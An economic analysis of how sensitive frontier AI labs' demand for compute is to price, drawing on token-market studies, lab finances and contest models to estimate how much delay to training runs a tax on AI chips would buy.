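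A sudden loss of supply would be far more informative. If an earthquake closed some data centres, leaving customers with 10 per cent less compute, and rents then rose by 50 per cent, we could estimate ε at about 0.26, because customers' plans would have barely changed since the day before. The rise in H100 rents had no such clear cause, but it does show that some customers value the compute at least as highly as the new rent.

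### Demand for AI tokens

Tokens are better suited to statistical work because thousands of customers buy them every day at many different prices. The most careful estimates are in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies.

Better models tend to cost more and also sell more, so simply comparing prices with sales would be misleading. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by studying open models, which developers publish for anyone to run. Several companies often sell access to the same open model at different prices. If one company cuts its price while the others don't, and its sales then rise relative to theirs, the model's quality can't be the reason.

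The data contain 32,539 observations, each covering one seller's sales of one model on one day. Adjusting only for the date and for features such as speed gave an ε of 0.55. Adjusting for which model was on sale raised it to 1.08. The preferred estimate is 1.11, which also allows for lasting differences between sellers and for daily changes in each model's popularity. Its standard error is 0.22, giving a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

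The elasticity of 1.11 measures how readily customers move between sellers of an identical product, so it doesn't mean that a 10 per cent rise in the price of all AI would reduce its use by 11 per cent. Drivers will fill up across the road if one petrol station raises its prices, but they will mostly pay the higher price if every station does. Demirer and colleagues say that the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller. That is the relevant elasticity here, because a worldwide chip tax would raise costs for every seller.

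The estimate of 1.11 is surprisingly low for sellers of the same product, and it partly reflects OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends many requests to cheaper sellers. If customers are this slow to switch to an identical product, they are unlikely to give up AI quickly when all of it becomes more expensive. Their response could still exceed this estimate, because sellers may raise prices when demand is strong, which would make customers look less sensitive than they are. The data also cover only day-to-day responses, so they can't show what a firm would do after two years of higher prices. Demirer and colleagues leave open a much larger long-run response, since firms take time to decide how much to use AI.

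The data also provide little evidence on how customers of OpenAI and Anthropic, the labs relevant here, respond to price changes. Both labs sell closed models, which only they and their partners can offer, and the price of a closed model changes in fewer than 2 per cent of weeks.

*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, gives a much lower figure. It plotted each model's price against its total use and found that a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. The study describes demand as inelastic, but it compares different models without adjusting for quality. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost nearly 40 times as much per token as a small model called Qwen 2 7B and had about 9,000 times the use, because it was much more capable. Such comparisons don't show how customers would respond if the price of a given model changed.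 Demirer and colleagues' estimate doubled when they adjusted for the model, which suggests how much this problem can matter. The 0.05 to 0.07 therefore shouldn't be used in any calculation about a tax.

AI customers may also have become more careful about costs in 2026. Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, suggested that a fall in an index of token spending showed users moving to cheaper or more efficient models. This is weak evidence, because the index also falls when individual models get cheaper. If users are switching, ε for tokens may be higher now than in the 2025 data, because a customer who moves to a smaller model uses less compute for the same number of tokens.

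A token elasticity also needs an adjustment like the one the previous section made between compute and chips, because the price of a token covers a lab's staff, other expenses and profit as well as compute. If compute makes up half of the price, an ε of 1 for tokens corresponds to an ε of only about 0.5 for the compute that serves customers. Token elasticity is an even less direct guide to demand for training compute, because customers don't pay for training by the hour.

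### Assumed values

Some published elasticities for AI are assumptions. In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) added AI computing to a large model of the American energy system. They assumed an ε between 0.2 and 0.7, used 0.7 in their main scenario and also tested 1.2. To justify the range, they cited research on internet services and bitcoin, and argued that electricity and compute are a small part of the value of AI services. That argument applies better to a bank that uses a chatbot than to a lab for which compute is one of the largest expenses.

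Kim and colleagues found that changing ε across this range moved AI's electricity use by no more than 5 per cent, and concluded that price-based policies would have limited leverage. That result depends on how much prices changed in their scenarios. If demand has a constant elasticity, moving ε from 0.7 to 1.2 changes the quantity demanded by 5 per cent when the price changes by about 10 per cent. So compute probably never became much more expensive in their model, and their result has little bearing on a tax that raises the price of compute by half.

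*AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for trading contracts on the future price of tokens, describes demand from independent developers as highly elastic, consumer chatbots as intermediate and business software as relatively inelastic. It calls demand from systems that need AI continuously, such as self-driving cars, extremely inelastic. The ordering is sensible, and it implies that ε for the whole market will fall as businesses come to depend on AI. But the paper, unlike others, gives no numbers to support it, and a lab deciding on the size of its next training run doesn't fit any of the four groups.

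### Does cheaper AI increase the use of compute?

Many people in the AI industry argue that making AI more efficient will increase total compute use. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and it requires a price elasticity of demand (ε) above 1.

Suppose a coding task takes an hour of chip time and costs $2, and better software halves both the chip time and the price. With an ε of 0.5, customers buy 1.4 times as many tasks, but total chip time falls by about 30 per cent because each task needs only half as much. With an ε of 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as many, and total chip time rises by about 40 per cent. If cheaper chips had lowered the price instead, each task would still have taken an hour, and chip use would have risen with any ε above zero. So a rise in chip purchases when chips get cheaper doesn't show that ε is above 1.

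Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, give a reason why total demand for compute might be "super-elastic", with an ε above 1. In their theoretical model, firms respond to cheaper tokens by redesigning their software to use more of them. They let a model reason for longer, remember more and use other tools, so each task takes more compute. Zhang and Zhang support the claim with a simulation, but they say it adds no mechanisms beyond those in the theory, so it isn't independent evidence about real buyers.

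In *State of AI*'s data, the average request grew from about 1,500 tokens of input to more than 6,000 in under two years. Over a similar period, the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold, according to Demirer and colleagues. But models also became much better, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from lower prices. Programming grew from 11 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. Programmers might well have started sending long files once models could work with them, even if prices hadn't changed.

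The history of computers is also ambiguous. Total spending on computers rose for decades while the price of a calculation fell, as it would if the price elasticity of demand, ε, were above 1. But new software, the internet and rising incomes also gave people reasons to spend more, so a simple comparison of prices and spending overstates the effect of price.

If the Jevons argument is right that efficiency gains will increase the demand for chips, a chip tax should reduce that demand substantially. With an ε of 1.5, a 15 per cent rise in the price of compute would reduce its use by 19 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for an ε of 0.5. The response might be slower when prices rise than when they fall, however. A firm that has rebuilt its software around AI agents may keep paying for them for years after the price goes up, even though it would never have built them at the higher price. That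 would make ε small at first and larger once firms replaced those systems.

### Which values fit a frontier lab?

The table lists the values discussed above. The values for Microsoft and Meta are calculated from their spending plans and depend on how much the two companies would have bought at the old prices.

| Source | Market | Time span | ε | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's plan | All data-centre capex | Months, 2026 | 0 to 1 | Price shock, unknown baseline |
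| Meta's plan | All data-centre capex | Months, 2026 | 0 to about 0.5 | Price shock, assumed demand growth of 0 to 4% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Tokens, between sellers of one open model | Days, 2025 | 1.11 | Estimate; whole market lower |
| *State of AI* | Tokens, between different models | None | 0.05 to 0.07 | Correlation, no adjustment for quality |
| Kim and colleagues | AI computing in the United States | To 2050 | 0.2 to 0.7; 1.2 as a test | Assumption |
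| Zhang and Zhang | All compute | Long run | Above 1 | Theory |

For a frontier lab over one year, an ε between 0 and 0.5 seems most plausible. The large buyers kept expanding after a 15 per cent price rise, and a lab's contracts and construction projects are hard to change within a year. The token estimates are consistent with this range because the response of the whole market should be well below 1.11.

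Over five years, a range of 0.5 to 1.2 is more reasonable. Most current contracts will have expired by then, and customers will have had time to change how they use AI. Labs' budgets will also matter more. If a lab can spend only what it earns and raises, and higher chip prices don't change that total, its ε is exactly 1. Its ε would be lower if investors covered part of the extra cost, and higher if more expensive AI drove away enough customers to shrink its budget.

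For calculations that need single values, elasticities of 0.3 over one year and 0.8 over five are reasonable, though both are judgements and very little data supports the five-year value. Both apply to the price of compute as a whole. With chips at 60 per cent of that price, the corresponding elasticities for the price of chips alone are about 0.2 and 0.5.

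## Why might labs keep buying at a higher price, and what could stop them?

For ε to be as low as 0.3, AI companies would have to find a lot of new money. If the price of compute rises by 60 per cent and purchases fall by only 13 per cent, total spending rises by 39 per cent. People who think companies would spend this much point to investors' enthusiasm for AI, the fear of losing a race for an enormous prize, and the growth of AI revenue. These help explain why companies buy so much compute today, but they are weaker evidence of how much companies would buy at a higher price.

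### The size of the tax bill

Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $196 billion of AI chip purchases in 2025. A 100 per cent tax, fully passed on to buyers, would have added another $196 billion if companies had bought the same number of chips. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $410 billion on capital expenditure of all kinds that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026).

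The tax would cost buyers more now. The same four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). If chip purchases have grown in proportion, they will total about $350 billion this year. The table shows what a 100 per cent tax would then cost buyers at different elasticities of demand for chips.

| ε for chips | Chips bought | Tax collected | Extra money buyers must find |
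|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| 0.2 | −13% | $305 billion | $260 billion |
| 0.5 | −29% | $250 billion | $145 billion |
| 1 | −50% | $175 billion | none |

If ε is 0.2, the previous section's one-year value for chips, buyers would need about $260 billion more in the first year of a 100 per cent tax. If ε is 1, they wouldn't need any new money, because they would spend the same $350 billion and the government would take half of it. A 10 per cent tax is much easier to pay, costing buyers about $28 billion extra at an ε of 0.2.

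### Can investors cover it?

AI companies have recently raised sums on this scale. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). In November, Anthropic raised more than $107 billion from its stock market listing and a private sale of shares to business partners, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported. Investors bought those shares even though the Nasdaq had fallen by more than 11 per cent since early October. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX had agreed a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

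But this money is paying for the build-out at today's prices, and a tax would require more. The largest buyers have also used up most of their spare cash. In the first nine months of 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta took in $144 billion more from their operations than they spent on capex. In the same months of 2026 the surplus was $1.3 billion, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Cancelling share buybacks is one of the less painful ways to find money for chips, but Alphabet and Meta have already done it. They spent over $66 billion on buybacks in those months of 2025 and nothing in 2026, so they have no buybacks left to cut to pay for a tax.

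In July Alphabet reported its first ever quarter of negative free cash flow, meaning that its capex exceeded the cash its operations brought in. UBS's *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade* (2026) warned that such pressure had increased the risk of AI spending falling in 2028. Alphabet's free cash flow in the September quarter was minus $9.1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). During that quarter it borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. Its share price fell by about 11 per cent after it published the results, though it had also missed analysts' profit forecasts.

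Despite this, Alphabet left its 2026 capex forecast unchanged in October and said that spending would rise significantly in 2027. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors "We can fund this plan", as Fitzgerald reported, in a quarter when Amazon's free cash flow was also negative. Bank of America thinks that the largest companies' capex could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in, according to LaC News24. Large companies will evidently borrow to buy compute, but they would have to borrow far more to buy the same amount under a heavy tax.

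OpenAI depends more on outside investors. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) first reported that the 2026 figure is roughly 80 per cent above OpenAI's earlier forecast. In July, OpenAI showed investors a plan to spend $856 billion on compute by 2030 while burning $278 billion of cash, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). If a tax raised the price of all that compute by 60 per cent, the plan would cost about $510 billion more. Unless OpenAI could charge its customers more, it would need nearly three times as much outside money as it had expected.

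Investors have recently become harder to persuade. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March. In the autumn it sought up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and got $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The valuation was still higher than in March, but the shortfall suggests that investors won't automatically cover whatever a lab's compute costs.

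### What a limited budget does to ε

As the previous section noted, a lab with a fixed budget has an ε of exactly 1. If it has $50 billion to spend on compute, it buys 50 billion units at $1 each, but only about 31 billion if a tax raises the price to $1.60. This is true even if its managers are certain that every extra chip would repay its cost ten times over, because they have no more money to spend.

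An ε below 1 therefore requires the budget to grow when prices rise. If each 1 per cent price rise increases the budget by b per cent, then

ε = 1 − b.

For ε to be 0.3, b has to be 0.7, which means that lenders, shareholders and customers together must cover about 70 per cent of the extra cost of keeping purchases level. They might do so for a small tax. A large tax gives investors a reason to hold back, because each dollar they put in buys less compute and probably earns a lower return. If they invest less than they did before the tax, b is negative and ε is above 1.

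Long contracts can keep ε low for a while even when the budget is fixed. Anthropic's prospectus lists seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, and 70 per cent of that amount is non-cancellable, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Suppose the lab with $50 billion has committed $35 billion of it at fixed prices and spends the other $15 billion on new capacity. If the price of new capacity rises by 60 per cent, that $15 billion buys 9.4 billion units. The lab's total falls from 50 billion units to 44.4 billion, which makes ε about 0.25.

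The tax has little effect on that lab because someone else pays it on the compute the lab has already ordered. The cloud company that promised this compute at a fixed price may still have to buy the chips, and its budget is limited too. If the contracts let the cloud company add the tax to the bill, the lab's committed compute would cost $56 billion, which is more than its whole budget. The lab couldn't cancel, so it would have to raise money quickly or renegotiate.

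Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases have grown since it first published that prospectus. An updated filing on 10 November put them at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Over the next year, Anthropic's purchases could depend more on whether those contracts allow for new taxes than on how much it wants compute.

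Chip suppliers may also help their customers pay. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, which all sell chips or compute, were among the partners in Anthropic's $26 billion private share sale. If a tax threatened their sales, suppliers with margins like Nvidia's could invest more in their customers. The chip's official price would rise by the full tax, but the investment would cover part of the increase, much like a price cut.

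### Does a race make labs ignore the price?

A company might pay almost anything for compute if it believed that the first lab to build a sufficiently powerful AI would win most of the market. Some of what AI companies tell investors is consistent with this belief. Amazon's Jassy called the present "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that spreading the company's capex over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the opportunity won't last that long. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, which the company calls "closing the loop". Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

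Companies have reasons to talk this way to people who are about to pay for their data centres. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the day the company's shares began trading that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety requires, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Even if the racing motive is as strong as its believers think, that wouldn't mean price makes little difference.

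Economists study races like this with a contest model. Suppose n equal firms compete for a prize worth V. Each firm buys an amount of compute x at a price p, and its chance of winning is its share of all the compute that the firms buy. Write X for that total. A firm's expected profit is

V × x/X − p × x.

Buying one more unit raises the firm's chance of winning by (X − x)/X², so the firm keeps buying until V(X − x)/X² equals p. Because the firms are equal, X is n times x. Substituting this in gives

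x = V(n − 1)/(n²p), and total spending npx = V(n − 1)/n.

Total spending doesn't depend on the price of compute. Four firms competing for a prize of $1 trillion will spend $750 billion between them at any price. If the price doubles, each firm buys half as much compute and still has a one-in-four chance of winning. So ε is exactly 1, as it was for the lab with a fixed budget. These firms could spend more, but they choose not to because their rivals face the same higher price and also buy less compute.

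A bigger prize or more competitors makes the firms spend more, but neither changes ε. Changing how much compute affects the odds doesn't change it either. If each firm's chance of winning depends on compute raised to some power r, total spending becomes rV(n − 1)/n, which still doesn't depend on the price (provided r isn't so large that firms would rather drop out). So a fierce race can explain why four companies are spending over $700 billion in a year, but it doesn't imply that a tax would leave their purchases unchanged.

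The model also explains why a lab might refuse to slow down alone but accept a tax on everyone. If one of the four firms halves its compute while the others don't, its chance of winning drops from 25 per cent to about 14 per cent. If all four halve their compute, their chances stay the same. Similarly, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, the company will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

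### When a race does make demand inelastic

In the economic model, ε falls below 1 only if a firm must buy some compute regardless of the price. The extreme case is a project that takes a fixed amount of compute and is worthless without it. Suppose the compute costs $50 billion and success is worth $200 billion. A firm that can borrow freely will still buy all of it if the price doubles or triples, so ε is zero in that range, but it will buy none if the price more than quadruples.

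A milder version lets firms compete after they have paid to enter. Suppose each firm needs K units of compute to train a competitive model at all, and only its compute above K improves its odds. The competition for odds works as before, so each firm buys

x = K + V(n − 1)/(n²p).

Only the compute a firm buys above its minimum responds to the price, so ε equals the share of the firm's compute above that minimum. If the minimum is 20 per cent of what the firm buys, ε is 0.8.

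Raising K lowers ε, but it also makes the race less profitable, which limits how far ε can fall. Each firm expects to win V/n and spends V(n − 1)/n² on compute above the minimum, which leaves V/n² to pay for the minimum. In the example with four firms and a $1 trillion prize, that is $62.5 billion out of total spending of $250 billion per firm. If K costs more than this, entering the race loses money. The minimum can therefore be at most a quarter of a firm's purchases, and ε can't fall below 0.75. With two firms the limit is 0.5.

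| Firms in the race | Lowest possible ε |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 |

These limits come from a simple model, and real companies could break them. Executives may overestimate their chances or value winning for reasons other than money, and a firm that has already paid for most of its minimum has less reason to leave. Compute also has uses outside the race. Still, anyone who cites the race as the reason for an ε of 0.3 needs to explain why firms would keep competing at a loss.

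If a tax pushes one firm out of the race, the others might buy more compute than if it had stayed, even though the industry buys less in total. Suppose the price rises until the minimum costs exactly $62.5 billion, and one of the four firms leaves. Total purchases fall by about 15 per cent, but each remaining firm buys about 14 per cent more than it did at that price with four firms, because it now has a better chance of winning.

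### Can AI revenue pay for dearer compute?

Revenue is the least speculative of the three explanations, since customers have already paid it. Anthropic's filings show revenue of $16.3 billion for the first six months of 2026 and $33.2 billion for the first nine, so it made about $16.9 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion annualised. Its quarterly revenue growth slowed from more than 140 per cent in the second quarter to around 47 per cent in the third, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

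OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter. Its run rate, or annual revenue at the current pace, was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and almost 20 per cent below its target. These figures come from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, whose article Hindustan Times published as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

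A run rate is less reliable than revenue. OpenAI adds what it earns from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent use, so one busy month can raise the figure a lot. The $50 billion run rate still looks consistent with the quarterly revenue. Revenue was growing by nearly half from one quarter to the next, so by the end of September OpenAI should have been earning well above the quarter's average. It also expects about $13 billion in revenue in the fourth quarter, or $52 billion a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is riskier, because the two companies have calculated revenue differently.

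OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, more than double its current run rate. That target may be optimistic, and investors are watching it closely. News that the run rate was flat contributed to a fall in technology shares that took 5.2 per cent off South Korea's main index in a day, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. Labs' ability to pay a tax with investor money therefore depends partly on their revenue. If revenue disappoints, they will find it harder to raise money when they most need it.

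Fast growth doesn't by itself make ε small, either. Revenue would cover most of a tax only if customers kept buying nearly as much AI when it costs more.

### From the demand for AI to the demand for compute

Most customers want answers, code or images, and don't care how many chips it takes to produce them. Economists call the resulting demand for chips derived demand. Let s be compute's share of the cost of an AI service, e the elasticity of demand for the service, and σ the ease with which a lab can replace compute with other inputs, such as engineers' time. If the price of compute rises by 1 per cent relative to other inputs, the lab uses σ per cent less compute relative to them. The elasticity of demand for compute is then

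ε = (1 − s)σ + s × e.

If s = 0.6, σ = 0.2 and e = 1.1, a 10 per cent rise in the price of compute makes the service 6 per cent more expensive to provide, because compute is 60 per cent of the cost. If the lab raises its prices to match, customers buy about 6.6 per cent less. The lab also finds ways to use 0.8 per cent less compute for each answer. In total, it buys about 7.4 per cent less compute, so ε is about 0.74.

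We can check the first of these numbers. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to Tully. The company was close to breaking even over the first half of the year, so compute was probably about half of its costs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* suggests a similar share for OpenAI, which had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Some of those payments may not have been for compute, and OpenAI also bought compute from other suppliers. These totals also mix the cost of serving customers with the cost of training, but a share of 0.5 looks at least as reasonable as 0.6.

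The values of σ and e are assumptions. An e of 1.1 is close to Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 1.11, which is probably too high for the whole market, at least in the short run. The results below keep σ at 0.2.

| Elasticity of demand for AI services (e) | ε if s = 0.5 | ε if s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 1.1 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.28 |

So the revenue argument can produce a low ε only if customers care little about the price of AI. The top row is close to the one-year value of 0.3. The middle row is close to the five-year value of 0.8, when customers have had time to change their habits.

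A higher σ would also raise ε. Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, according to Fitzgerald, which suggests that engineers can save a lot of compute when they try. But Meta is planning those savings without a tax, so they would count towards σ only if a higher price made Meta save more or save sooner. A company already aiming for a tenfold gain may not have many easy savings left.

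The formula also assumes that labs pass their higher costs on to customers. OpenAI has been cutting prices aggressively to win business, and it might absorb a tax for a while. Its customers would then have no reason to use less AI. OpenAI would need more money from investors instead, and the limits on its budget would matter again.

### Why training is different

The idea of derived demand fits the compute used to serve customers better than the compute used to train models. When customers ask more questions, a lab needs more chips to answer them, but the size of its next training run is an investment decision. A lab that funds training with the money left after serving customers could be very sensitive to chip prices.

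Suppose a lab earns $40 billion a year. It spends $10 billion on staff and other expenses, $15 billion on compute for customers and the remaining $15 billion on compute for training. A tax raises the price of compute by 60 per cent. If the lab serves the same customers at the same prices, their compute now costs $24 billion, leaving $6 billion for training. At the new price, that buys a quarter of the training compute the lab had before. The lab's ε for training is about 3, even though its customers haven't changed their behaviour.

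The lab could avoid this by raising its own prices or finding $18 billion a year elsewhere. Anthropic could probably find the money. It had $131 billion in hand before its listing, according to Mowshowitz, and its third-quarter operating loss was only $567 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI would find it harder. It has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet and burns $40 billion a year, so it could last a little over three years without new funding, or a little over two if it spent another $18 billion a year.

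## How much delay does a given tax rate buy?

A tax that doubles the price of AI chips would delay frontier training runs by less than two years if labs' budgets keep growing. The price-performance of chips doubles about every two years, so about two years after the tax, a dollar would buy as much computing performance as it did before. Training runs would therefore happen about two years late if budgets stayed the same, but budgets have been growing much faster than chips have been getting cheaper.

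### How fast do chips get cheaper?

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the average dollar spent on AI chips had bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years. The 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years includes the two-year doubling time that older estimates suggested.

To get this figure, Epoch added up the performance of all the chips of 24 types sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It divided each quarter's total by the chips' inflation-adjusted cost and fitted a steady growth rate to the 12 results. It measured performance as a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Chips can do more operations per second on less precise numbers, so multiplying by the number of bits keeps them from looking better for that reason alone.

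A comparison over a longer period gives much the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much, after inflation, as the P100 did in 2016. Epoch calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective. It went on sale about nine years after the P100, so cost-effectiveness rose by about 49 per cent a year.

Progress was uneven, however. From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year, because buyers spent mostly on the H100 and closely related chips. It then grew by roughly 100 per cent a year as they moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. The time needed to offset a tax would therefore have depended on when the tax began. If a tax had doubled chip prices in early 2023, performance per dollar would have taken more than two years to recover on Epoch's quarterly figures,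 compared with about one year for the same tax in spring 2024.

The estimate may also be too optimistic for 2026. Its data stop at the end of 2025, before the jump in memory prices, and Epoch used a single price throughout for most chips. A company that now pays more for the same accelerator gets less performance per dollar than the trend implies. Peak performance is also an imperfect measure, because software and the connections between chips affect how much useful work they do. The figure of 1.7 years is still reasonable to use as an approximation.

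### What the two-year rule measures

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute, and a tax doubles the price, so the lab can buy only half as much. If the price then falls in line with Epoch's trend, $10 billion will buy the original amount again after 1.7 years. The training run is therefore 1.7 years late, which matches the rule.

The rule works for this lab because its budget never changes. The lab doesn't spend more when the tax arrives, so its price elasticity of demand for compute, ε, is exactly 1. Its budget also doesn't grow in later years, so it has to wait for cheaper chips to make up the whole shortfall.

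If the lab's budget was already growing 3.5-fold every year, the lab still loses half of its compute when the tax arrives, but it is back to the original amount after about five months. By then, a larger budget and slightly cheaper chips have together doubled what it can buy, although compute still costs twice what it would have cost without the tax.

The rule also needs some care because the tax applies to only part of the cost of compute. If chips make up 60 per cent of the total, a 100 per cent tax that buyers pay in full raises the cost of $100 of compute to $160. If buildings, power and other costs stay at $40 for this amount of compute, the total returns to $100 only when the taxed price of the chips has fallen from $120 to $60, which takes 1.7 years. If the other costs fall as fast as chip prices, it takes about 14 months. The actual delay is probably somewhere in between, because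 newer chips need less space and power for the same work, but concrete and electricity aren't getting cheaper by a third every year.

### The delay formula

To allow for growing budgets, we need the growth rate of compute as a whole. Suppose that the compute available for the largest training runs grows by a factor of G each year without a tax. A tax multiplies the price of compute by m and leaves labs with m^(−ε) times the compute they would otherwise have had. The delay, D, is the time that growth takes to make up the difference, measured in years:

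G^D = m^ε.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

D = ε × ln(m) / g, where g = ln(G).

A constant tax on value delays training runs of every size by the same amount of time. If it makes a run of 10^27 operations three months late, it also makes a run of 10^28 operations three months late. The formula assumes that a lab bought all its compute at the taxed price, so it overstates the delay in the early years, when much of the lab's compute still comes from untaxed chips.

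Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts last updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020, which makes g about 1.61. If the price of compute doubles and ε is 1, the delay is 0.693/1.61 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. This is also the time that training compute takes to double, because a lab that can afford only half as much compute has one doubling to make up.

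The margin of error on the growth rate is fairly small. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year. The same doubling of price would delay a run by 6 months at the bottom of that range and 4.6 months at the top. In an earlier report, Epoch AI recommended 4 to 5 times a year as the baseline for future growth, before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

Most of this growth comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, the cost of frontier training runs is rising 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 49 per cent annual gain in price-performance gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, larger budgets account for about three-quarters of the growth and cheaper computation for the rest. The two-year rule is so inaccurate for training runs because it leaves out the growth in budgets.

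Estimates of cost growth vary more than estimates of compute growth. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. That figure includes energy and only the share of the hardware's cost that each run used up. If spending grew 2.4-fold a year, with the same gain in price-performance as before, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. At an ε of 1, a doubling of price would then delay a run by 6.5 months instead of 5.2. The two estimates may differ because they start in different years, since spending may well have sped up after 2020.

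The table gives the delay in months for three price multipliers. "As now" means compute keeps growing fivefold a year. "None" means budgets change once, when the tax begins, and then stay flat, so compute grows 49 per cent a year.

| Price multiplier (m) | Growth in labs' budgets | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | As now | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 1.25 | None | 1.3 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 10 |
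| 2 | As now | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| 2 | None | 4.2 | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| 5 | As now | 2.4 | 6.0 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | None | 9.7 | 24 | 48 | 73 |

The two-year rule corresponds to the 21-month delay from doubling the price when ε is 1 and budgets are flat. If budgets grow at their current rate, every delay is about a quarter as long, so a mistake about budgets can change the estimated delay as much as a fourfold mistake about ε.

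The largest buyers are still spending more each year, so flat budgets are a useful extreme case rather than a forecast. But these buyers can't increase their budgets 3.5-fold a year for long, and a tax can cause a long delay much more easily once that growth ends.

With the values of ε suggested earlier (0.3 over one year and 0.8 over five), doubling the price of compute would delay runs by about 1.5 months at first. The delay would grow to about 4 months as contracts expired and customers adjusted.

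### What would a one-year delay take?

Turning the formula round gives the price multiplier needed for a chosen delay:

m = G^(D/ε).

If compute grows 5-fold a year, a one-year delay requires the price of compute to rise by a factor of 5^(1/ε), where ε is the price elasticity of demand for compute, in absolute value. The price has to rise 5-fold if ε is 1 and 25-fold if ε is 0.5. If chips make up 60 per cent of the cost of compute and the tax is fully passed on, these increases require tax rates of about 670 per cent and 4,000 per cent. If ε is 0.3, the price has to rise more than 200-fold.

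The last two of those prices aren't believable because they imply that buyers would spend far more than they could. With an ε of 0.5, buyers would respond to a price 25 times as high by purchasing a fifth as much compute, which would still mean spending five times as much. If the four largest buyers did that, their capex would go from over $700 billion a year to more than $3.5 trillion. They would run out of money long before then, and a buyer that can't increase its spending has an ε of at least 1.

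A more realistic calculation lets ε rise with the price. Suppose ε is 0.5 until the price of compute has doubled, and 1 after that. The doubling produces a delay of 2.6 months. The remaining 9.4 months of a one-year delay require the price to rise by another factor of about 3.5, which makes m about 7. That requires a chip tax of roughly 1,000 per cent. The point at which ε changes is arbitrary, but the calculation shows that the evidence for a low ε, which comes from price rises of around 15 per cent, is a poor guide to the tax needed for a long delay.

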